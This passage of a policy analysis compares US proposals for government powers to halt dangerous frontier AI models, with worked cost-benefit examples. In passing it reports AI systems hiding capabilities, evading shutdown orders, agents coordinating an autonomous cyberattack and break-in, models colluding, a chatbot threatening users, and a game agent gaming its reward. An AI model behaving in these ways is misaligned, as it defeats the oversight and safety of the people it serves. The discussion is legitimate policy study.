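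Even aircraft certification can fail. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after relying on Boeing employees for much of the checking. One faulty sensor could cause a flight-control system to push the nose down, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An approval regime therefore also needs an emergency power to stop the use of something it has already approved.

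Drug approval relies more on direct testing. A company must present substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works, and show that it is safe enough for its intended use. The patients in these trials resemble those who will later take the drug, and they are not trying to make it more harmful, whereas the people who test a model can only imitate attackers. Models also change faster than drugs. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application in about ten months, and by the end of a review that long, a developer would often have replaced the model.

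Prior approval needs a published standard, accepted ways to test against it, a product that doesn't change during review, and enough expert staff. AI regulators lack the standard and the accepted tests. In September, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government safety standards (ARI, 2026). Without such standards, an approval office would have to judge each model against its developer's own criteria, or refuse it for reasons the developer could not have anticipated.

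The case for prior approval is strongest for publishing a dangerous model's weights, and weaker for a chatbot if someone has the authority to make the developer withdraw it.

### The federal proposals

Most of the leading federal proposals would let the government intervene when it sees a severe danger, but none would require approval for every frontier model.

| Proposal and status | What allows a stop | Who decides | Time limits | Appeal |
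|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925; in House committees | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917; in a House committee | Incidents such as loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Developer reports incidents within 15 days | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with five days allowed for a decision |
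| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar; under negotiation in September | Models that officials consider unsafe | Under negotiation, with a role for the Secretary of Commerce | Not settled in September | Federal court |
| Anthropic's June framework and draft AEGIS Act; shared privately with lawmakers | In the draft, a foreseeable and imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluator reports within 72 hours | The judge decides before any suspension |

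The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. For example, an order could leave the model available to hospitals but block everyone else. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

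The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and rule. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

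Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) emphasises that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. The burden is light, because the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence", a term missing from the bill's definitions. In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary also rules on the Secretary's own order. In court, the burden effectively moves to the developer, since a judge can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

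The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was referred to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with emergencies. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)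 lists other possible triggers, such as a model that hides its capabilities or evades a shutdown order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let a developer ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. That is sensible if AI agents are attacking a power grid, because even a short pause in the shutdown could be disastrous.

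The bill has a serious gap, however. It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

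In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a broader "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a company for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would put part of the burden on developers long before an emergency, although it was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

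*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. In mid-October the press still described it as a draft. President Trump had meanwhile said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he might not sign a new law.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's June framework called for a government power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments of the most powerful models. The AEGIS Act, a draft bill the company circulated in October, would turn this power into a court procedure. Independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to suspend the model but could not suspend it on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* also reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from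 stopping a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Much of the attention went to the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that journalists considered this a high standard, and notes that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote it. The company has an obvious interest in making a shutdown difficult.

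The threshold refers to harm that a model might cause, so the government would not have to wait for 50 casualties. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use the same figures as the draft, so the casualty figures cannot explain that difference.

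The need for a judge's approval is one likely explanation, and the list of dangers is another. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could guide someone through making nerve gas might fall outside Anthropic's draft, however many people it endangered.

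The figures matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because an outbreak serious enough to worry a regulator would probably harm far more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, so 100 separate attacks costing $50 million each would not reach its threshold, despite a total of $5 billion. Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether an attack would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion.

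The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than either figure. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition could cover a model available today that has a small but material chance of causing a disaster next year, because the risk is already present. But a court might give weight to the word "emergency" in the section's title and require the disaster itself to be close.

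Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, appears to read it more narrowly. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating how likely the harm must be and over what period.

### One model under each regime

Suppose a developer meets every proposal's size threshold. Its staff are already using a new model, which it plans to release publicly on day 30. On day 0, an independent evaluator reports that the model materially helped with a biological weapon in three of ten trials with its planned safeguards on.

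The result shows that the safeguards can fail. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

| Regime | Could it stop the release? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Yes | The model stays unreleased until the developer shows that it has dealt with the problem |
| 60-day notice, filed on day 0 | Only until day 60 | After that, the agency needs another power |
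| Agency objection | Yes | As soon as the agency has the report and can state its reasons |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the Secretary considers the risk imminent | Possibly from day 3 |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, if a judge accepts that the risk is imminent | Report by day 3, then whenever the judge rules |
| Senate draft | Perhaps | Officials could at least demand proof of precautions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Only after release and a qualifying incident |

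Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary served a provisional order on day 3, the developer would have until day 13 to ask for a hearing, and a ruling on a last-minute request would be due by day 43. The provisional order would end on day 48 at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until day 138.

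The 72 hours start only when the evaluator decides that the risk is imminent. An evaluator might hesitate for weeks, especially if the developer promised to repair the safeguards before release. The developer could also argue that an unreleased model cannot pose an imminent risk to the public. This argument is weaker if the company's staff already use the model, or if the company's security is too poor to prevent its theft. A law could avoid the dispute by requiring evaluators to report any result above a stated level and letting officials decide whether the risk is imminent.

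The developer might add a filter and pass the next ten trials. Ten passes would be a poor reason to lift an order, because they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it. These should include the number of trials and who will run them, so that neither side can change the test after seeing the results.

The three state laws would not allow such a stop, and the European Commission's powers apply once a developer has placed a model on the EU market. If prior approval covered only public release, the developer's staff could still use the model while the agency considered it.

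### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can block a model that would have done no harm, or allow one that causes a disaster. A simple rule compares the costs of these errors. If *p* is the probability that release causes a harm which a delay would prevent, *H* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of the delay, blocking pays when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the delay costs $20 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, blocking the model is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. If the harm would cost $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

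For a large developer, $20 million may be too low. Stopping a model that would bring in $5 billion a year would cost the developer about $400 million in sales each month.

| Cost of delay | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| $400 million | 40% | 0.4% |

Lost sales are an imperfect measure of what society loses, because customers may buy the model later or use a rival's. But they show how easily a developer and a regulator can reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

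The invented figures from the section on risk assessment show how the rule might apply to the evaluator's finding. In that example, an unprotected model added 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, so a 45-day order would avoid about 0.0012. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the order is worth about $1.2 million, far less than the $20 million cost of the delay. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the order is worth about $123 million, so blocking the model is better. But if the developer first adds safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, the benefit of blocking falls to about $12 million, and release is better. Giving a company the chance to fix the problem can therefore be better than either blocking the model or releasing it unchanged.

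The rule assumes that the delay prevents the harm. If 45 days of extra work would remove only half the risk, the threshold doubles, from 2% to 4% in the first example. If nobody uses the time, the order postpones the danger without reducing it. Blocking the model would also have less benefit if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

Delaying a model also helps some people and hurts others. A delay might keep software companies from finding flaws before attackers do, or hold up medical research, and the people who lose out may never know it. Someone has to put a value on the lives at stake to include them in *H*.

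The probability is the hardest number to obtain. Nobody can test a model well enough to show that the chance of a disaster is below one in 5,000, so if the developer had to prove this, the rule would amount to a ban on any model that might cause $100 billion of harm. If the government had to prove that the chance was at least that high, it could almost never act. A more workable rule would let a regulator act on weak evidence if the restriction was short or partial, and require stronger evidence the longer it lasted. The regulator could start by limiting access to vetted users, which would be much less disruptive than withdrawing the model from everyone.

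Officials also have their own reasons to err on the side of stopping a model. Voters will blame a regulator for a disaster that follows an approval, but rarely notice a useful product that arrived six months late. AI companies can push the other way by lobbying and threatening to move elsewhere.

### Keeping the power out of politics

The US government has already restricted a company's models without a law designed for the purpose. The export controls of 12 June formally applied to access by non-US citizens, but they led Anthropic to stop offering the two affected models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News. In February, the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon, according to CNA.

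Officials may have had good security reasons for the restrictions, and the timing does not prove that they were punishing Anthropic. But export law gives outsiders few ways to find out. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, and officials do not have to publish a finding that a model is dangerous. The restrictions also worried other governments. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

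Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an attack. He also fears that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The June restrictions on models support his first worry, but they also weaken the case for leaving the law as it is, because officials imposed them without a kill switch act. A specific statute could replace a vague power with a limited one.

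Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. A developer could challenge any action that bypassed the procedure.

However, the exclusivity clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials who said they were worried about foreign access or military procurement could probably still use other laws. The June restrictions might have been lawful even if the FRONTIER Act had been in force.

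Its provisional orders are also open to abuse. The Secretary could issue one without a technical assessment and would not have to publish it. No court could review it until a final order followed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore impose an 18-day suspension, the length of the June restrictions, and let it lapse without ever having to defend the evidence before a judge. The bill prevents repeated provisional orders on the same facts, but a single 45-day suspension could ruin a product launch or a share sale.

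Anthropic's requirement for a judge's approval gives better protection against this kind of abuse, but it is slower, and few judges could assess a dispute about jailbreaks without expert help. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so a law could combine the two approaches. The Secretary could stop a model immediately for perhaps seven days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Requiring a senior technical official to agree would be another check. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

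Officials could also commit the opposite abuse by failing to act against a politically friendly company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so an evaluator could refer a dangerous model and receive no response. The twice-yearly report to Congress must cover the orders the Secretary issues, but the bill does not explicitly require it to list the referrals the Secretary rejects. The exclusivity clause would also stop other agencies from acting on the same ground, so the Secretary could protect a company by leaving a referral unanswered.

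## How can a law cover capabilities that are not yet known?

A power to stop dangerous models is useful only if the law's definition of danger covers them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk partly by listing ways a model could cause a disaster. If a model could cause one in a way not on the list, officials may have no power over the model.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

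Each new generation of frontier AI models partly restarts the dilemma. Regulators may learn a lot about chatbots, and then developers turn the same kind of model into agents that work for hours without supervision. Some of what regulators learned still applies, but nobody can be sure how much.

### What a legislator might not know

Sometimes a legislator knows about a danger but not how large it is. Biological weapons are a widely recognized danger, but nobody has a good estimate of how many people try to make them or how much an AI model helps. A law can name this danger and require a safety margin.

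In other cases people know what a model can do but have not foreseen how that ability will be used. OpenAI knew before July 2026 that its agents could write files and send messages. Hundreds of them used these ordinary abilities to organise an attack together. A law that treated writing files as a dangerous capability would have covered almost every program.

Capabilities that nobody has identified yet are the hardest to cover. A legislator drafting an AI bill in 2019 could not have included a clause on jailbreaking chatbots, because the chatbots that people now jailbreak did not exist. The law has to cover such capabilities indirectly, for example by basing its rules on the size of the harm, imposing a duty to search for new dangers, or letting an official add to the list of covered capabilities later.

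### Broad standards and a duty to search

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The speed limit is easier to follow and enforce, but it allows some dangerous driving at 50 and forbids some safe driving at 60. The standard also covers kinds of dangerous driving that the legislature never imagined.

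The EU's Code of Practice contains standards of this sort. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If someone invents a better way to detect agents secretly working together, companies should start using it without anyone having to amend the Code.

Broad standards make the law less certain. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned contracts "in restraint of trade", and the Supreme Court took until 1911 to settle that this meant only unreasonable restraints. An AI developer might similarly have to guess whether its monitoring counts as state of the art until a court ruled on it after an accident.

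A vague law can also cover far too much. The American computer crime statute forbids using a computer "without authorization". According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a literal reading of the statute made criminals of hundreds of millions of people who shared a password or looked at social media at work. Prosecutors brought several cases on this reading before the courts narrowed the statute.

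A law can give developers a duty to search for risks that the legislature missed. Developers are the right party to do this because they usually see a new ability before anyone else does. Signatories of the EU's Code must look beyond the four listed risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, notes that the possible harms range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes.

But a duty to search is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a competent search would have found the danger, and almost any danger looks obvious afterwards. A regulator could more easily check whether a company kept records of how long its testers explored the model, what odd behaviour they saw, and why they dismissed it. Companies would also need a duty to follow up on what they find, since finding the behaviour was not the problem at OpenAI, where staff noticed the agents' messages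 in May.

Employees may also notice a danger that their company ignores. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. They support a Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. A clause that broad can cover capabilities that were unknown when the law was written.

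### Letting officials update the law

A legislature can also let an agency change a definition. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

California considered a similar power in 2024. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes an amendment that, from 2027, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model. Under the version that Governor Newsom vetoed, a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed that figure.

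A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the Californian threshold would have been more or less obsolete. This slightly overstates the case, because the $6 million excludes earlier research, and R1 was not necessarily a catastrophic danger that the law needed to cover. But they are right that changing the threshold would have required a new bill. Congress is even slower, and only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

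Federal agencies can move faster. They normally have to publish a proposal, take comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule, but they can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted two chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The new rule took effect in less than a week, but it came a year after the original limits.

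The Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, but few statutes fail this test. The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

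A federal agency therefore could not safely rely on a general phrase about protecting the public to impose strict rules on a danger that Congress had never mentioned. Congress would have to state expressly that the agency may add new dangers, on what criteria, and what it may then require of developers. Winter and Bullock similarly suggest limiting the scope of delegated powers and keeping agencies under close congressional oversight. These precautions make officials more accountable, but they also narrow the agency's power, and Congress can most easily give clear authority over dangers it has already thought of. State constitutions govern state agencies, so New York's new office may have more freedom.

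Another option is for the law to refer to a technical standard, a detailed document that engineers agree on. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard will be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the developer can rely on the Code. California's SB 53 requires less of large developers, who must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

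Engineers can usually revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But many of these engineers work for the companies that will have to follow the standard, and voters cannot remove them. American federal rules can adopt only a particular edition of a standard, so if the engineers publish a better one, the agency has to make a new rule to adopt it, which loses much of the time saved.

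### Reviews, triggers and bills written in advance

According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature then decides what to change.

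The department must review each year whether the law covers the right companies, but the required review does not include the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine the dangers the law covers. This is a serious omission in a law about a fast-moving technology. The legislature could correct it by adding both terms to the list of definitions the department must review.

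An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review, because the law ends if they do nothing. But a 2015 statute that protects American companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. An AI safety law could lapse in the same way during an emergency. A safer law would put the expiry date on a particular threshold and make the regulator's basic powers permanent.

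Some powers begin only after a specified event, such as an incident that kills ten people under the AI Kill Switch Act. A trigger based on harm can cover a capability that nobody has named, because it does not require anyone to predict how a model will cause the harm. But it works only after people have been hurt. A trigger based on a capability can work earlier, but only if someone has named the capability and can measure it.

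A law could also require an outside review whenever a model reaches a tier of dangerous ability much earlier than its developer predicted, or does something in testing that the developer's risk assessment did not consider. The EU's Code already makes companies estimate when their models will reach the next tier. Developers would respond to such a law by making their predictions vague, so the regulator would have to limit how wide a range they could give.

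Finally, a government can draft a bill before it is needed. Britain had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which officials adapted when Covid-19 arrived. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020 and it became law on 25 March. That left members of parliament little time to examine it, so it would be better to publish and debate such drafts before an emergency. Advance drafting also has limits, as ministers imposed the English lockdowns mainly under broad powers that parliament had added to an older public health statute in 2008, not under the new Act.

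The table shows how well each technique deals with the three kinds of ignorance.

| Technique | Known danger of unknown size | Known ability with an unforeseen use | Ability nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standard | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its meaning may be unclear until after an accident |
| Duty to search | Partly; research can narrow the estimate | Yes, if the search finds it | Yes, if the search finds it |
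| Threshold an agency can amend | Yes | Once someone notices the use | Once someone names the ability |
| Technical standard | Yes | Once engineers agree on a response | Once engineers agree on a response |
| Scheduled review | Yes | At the next review | At the next review, if someone has noticed it |
| Trigger based on harm | Yes, after harm | Yes, after harm | Yes, after harm |
| Trigger based on a capability | Yes | Sometimes | No |
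| Bill drafted in advance | Yes | Only if the draft is broad | Only if the draft is broad |

The duty to search offers the best chance of finding an unnamed capability before it does damage. But it is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on what the search finds, so a law also needs a broad standard or a list that officials can extend.

### How a rule drifts from its purpose

Even a capability that legislators have named is often hard to measure, so the law uses a proxy, such as training compute for dangerous ability. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines what happens when a proxy stops serving the law's purpose, and compares this with a failure in AI training. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The agent drove in circles to collect bonuses, crashed into other boats, and never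 finished the race.

A proxy can be too narrow from the start. In 1992, Congress required a royalty on devices that make digital copies of music. It expected people to use digital tape recorders, and its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. The law was obsolete in less than six years. When the music industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the device.

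People can also evade a rule based on a proxy by staying just outside its limits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would strike before completing a full orbit, which the treaty did not forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just below the compute threshold.

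The definition may also be too wide. In 2011 Nevada accidentally applied its rules for driverless cars to ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and had to repeal and replace the law.

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is American export control on supercomputers. In 1991 the government restricted any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. It raised this limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion, doubling it about once a year on average. By then engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, and no limit on the speed of a single machine could prevent this. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

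The officials who ran these controls could change the threshold and often did. They failed because speed per machine had become the wrong thing to measure. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it adjusted the compute threshold every year while the danger came from hundreds of agents working together, or from one model running for much longer. The agency needs the authority to change what it measures as well as the threshold.

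*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, updating them quickly, and stating a law's purpose in its text so that judges can interpret unclear definitions. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. In the music case, the judges recognised that their ruling would "effectively eviscerate" the law, but they would not override its plain words. So although a purpose clause can help when a definition is ambiguous, it probably cannot make a law cover something its definition clearly leaves out.

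These examples show several ways rules can drift, and that even frequent amendment may not be enough to prevent it. The article selects cases in which rules did drift, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Testing two lists against 2026

The EU published its Code in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Both predate three developments in 2026: AI agents carried out a serious cyberattack on their own, hundreds of agents coordinated with one another, and AI began to speed up AI research substantially. The table compares these developments with what each text lists.

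| Development | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberattack | Listed, under both cyberattacks and loss of control | Listed, as a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", but only if it could cause harm above the legal threshold |
| Coordination among many agents | Not one of the four listed risks, but an appendix tells companies to consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems | Not mentioned |
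| AI doing AI research | Not one of the four listed risks, but companies must consider it as a possible source of risk | Not mentioned, although large developers must describe how they manage risks from internal use |

The lists did best on autonomous cyberattack. California's wording described the July break-in quite closely ten months before it happened. The drafters of both texts had foreseen the danger, but other conditions in the law left officials with little power over the break-in. The damage was apparently far below California's threshold, and the EU's duties do not cover an unreleased prototype. Legislators should check such conditions as carefully as the list.

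California's SB 53 has a gap when agents coordinate. It refers to harm from a single incident "involving a frontier model". If a thousand copies of one model carried out an attack together, a court would probably treat it as one incident. But if agents from five companies cooperated, and some of the models were below the compute threshold, each developer could argue that its own model had not materially contributed to the harm.

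California's law does not easily cover a model's ability to do AI research, because the research does not injure anyone directly. A model that designs a dangerous successor would count only if a court traced the eventual harm back to it. The EU's Code handles this better by treating the ability as a source of other risks, so a company has to consider it before any harm occurs.

The Code did better overall, mainly because it combines a short list of compulsory risks with a wider search. But a wider list will always do better on this kind of test. The Code's broadest categories, such as harm to "society as a whole", could cover almost anything, so they give a developer little idea of what to do first.

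The test is also easier than the problem it is meant to represent, because researchers had warned about all three developments before 2025 and the drafters could take them from existing work. It shows that legislators can anticipate dangers specialists have already named, but not how either text would handle a capability nobody has thought of.

### Waiting for proof or acting on plausible danger

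Some economists would rather wait before writing new rules. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, urge the American government to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while it gathers evidence. They argue that waiting has "option value", because the government can still regulate later, while companies may never recover the costs of a premature rule. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the regulator to a business that postpones an investment until it knows more.

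A simple model shows when this argument holds. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *C* the cost of a rule, and *H* the harm the rule would prevent if adopted now. Let *q* be the share of that harm that would occur during the wait. If waiting reveals whether the danger is real, it is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × C > p × q × H

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary rule. The right side is the expected harm while everyone waits.

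Suppose a strict rule costs $10 billion, the danger has a 20% chance of being real, and a quarter of the harm would occur while the government waits. Waiting saves an expected $8 billion, because there is an 80% chance that the rule is unnecessary. If the total harm would be $100 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $5 billion and is the better choice. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the expected cost rises to $50 billion and the government should act now.

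For a reporting duty that costs $100 million, the expected saving from waiting is only $80 million, so the government should act immediately if the harm would exceed $1.6 billion. The same argument can therefore support adopting a reporting duty immediately while delaying a ban. The saving also depends on useful evidence arriving during the wait. If nobody collects any, waiting saves little or nothing.

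Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that much of this evidence will not emerge without deliberate effort, because companies decide what to disclose and some harms are harder to study than others. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. A clean safety record can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the disaster.

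Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because a process rule produces the missing information.

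They propose 15 such measures, including registering models, documenting shutdown procedures and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted another five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

The Hugging Face incident supports Casper and colleagues' case, because OpenAI did not share the warning signs of May and June outside the company. A duty to report them could have given a regulator several weeks to ask questions. But some process rules are more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. Independent risk assessment, which is on their list, could delay a release by months if the law required it first. They also point out that tobacco companies demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. That is a good reason to consider who is asking for evidence, but it does not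 show that a particular critic of AI regulation is wrong.

Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report after he vetoed SB 1047. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) describes the March draft, which found the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive but urged legislators to prepare for future risks. The draft noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because physicists could use well-tested theory to estimate the force of a nuclear explosion before the first one, while no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will be able to do.

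The draft mainly recommended more disclosure, better outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, which are much less burdensome than a ban and can be justified without such a strong comparison. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June, and SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law. One of the report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-written an article that Casper and colleagues criticised for setting too high a standard of evidence for highly committal policies. The two sides therefore agree on a good deal of disclosure and disagree mostly about what evidence should justify stricter measures, such as blocking a model.

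Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a way to start managing AI risk before the evidence is complete. He thinks mature methods could take decades to develop, so companies should treat their safety practices like software, releasing an early version, finding the problems and revising it often. Google DeepMind took this approach in 2024 when it described its first safety framework as exploratory. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, asks critics to focus less on whether an early version is rigorous and more on how often the company improves it.

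This advice is sensible for companies and agencies but harder for a legislature to follow. Revisions can also weaken a policy, as when xAI deleted its thresholds and Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause. A law could let a company tighten its framework at any time but require a regulator's consent to loosen it. Companies would then have a reason to start with weak frameworks, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum.

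Revising a law over time also requires feedback, and rules meant to prevent catastrophes have to get it mostly from near misses. California doesn't require developers to report stolen model weights unless someone is hurt, so its regulators may never hear about many of the events that would help them improve the law.

The economist Noah Smith objected in a 2024 post on his blog, Noahpinion, that SB 1047 would require companies to know what a model could do before they trained it, which he believed was impossible. Even after GPT-4 had been available for more than a year, he wrote, nobody knew whether any malicious person could use it to cause a catastrophe. He expected companies to respond with worthless assurances of total safety that nobody could check.

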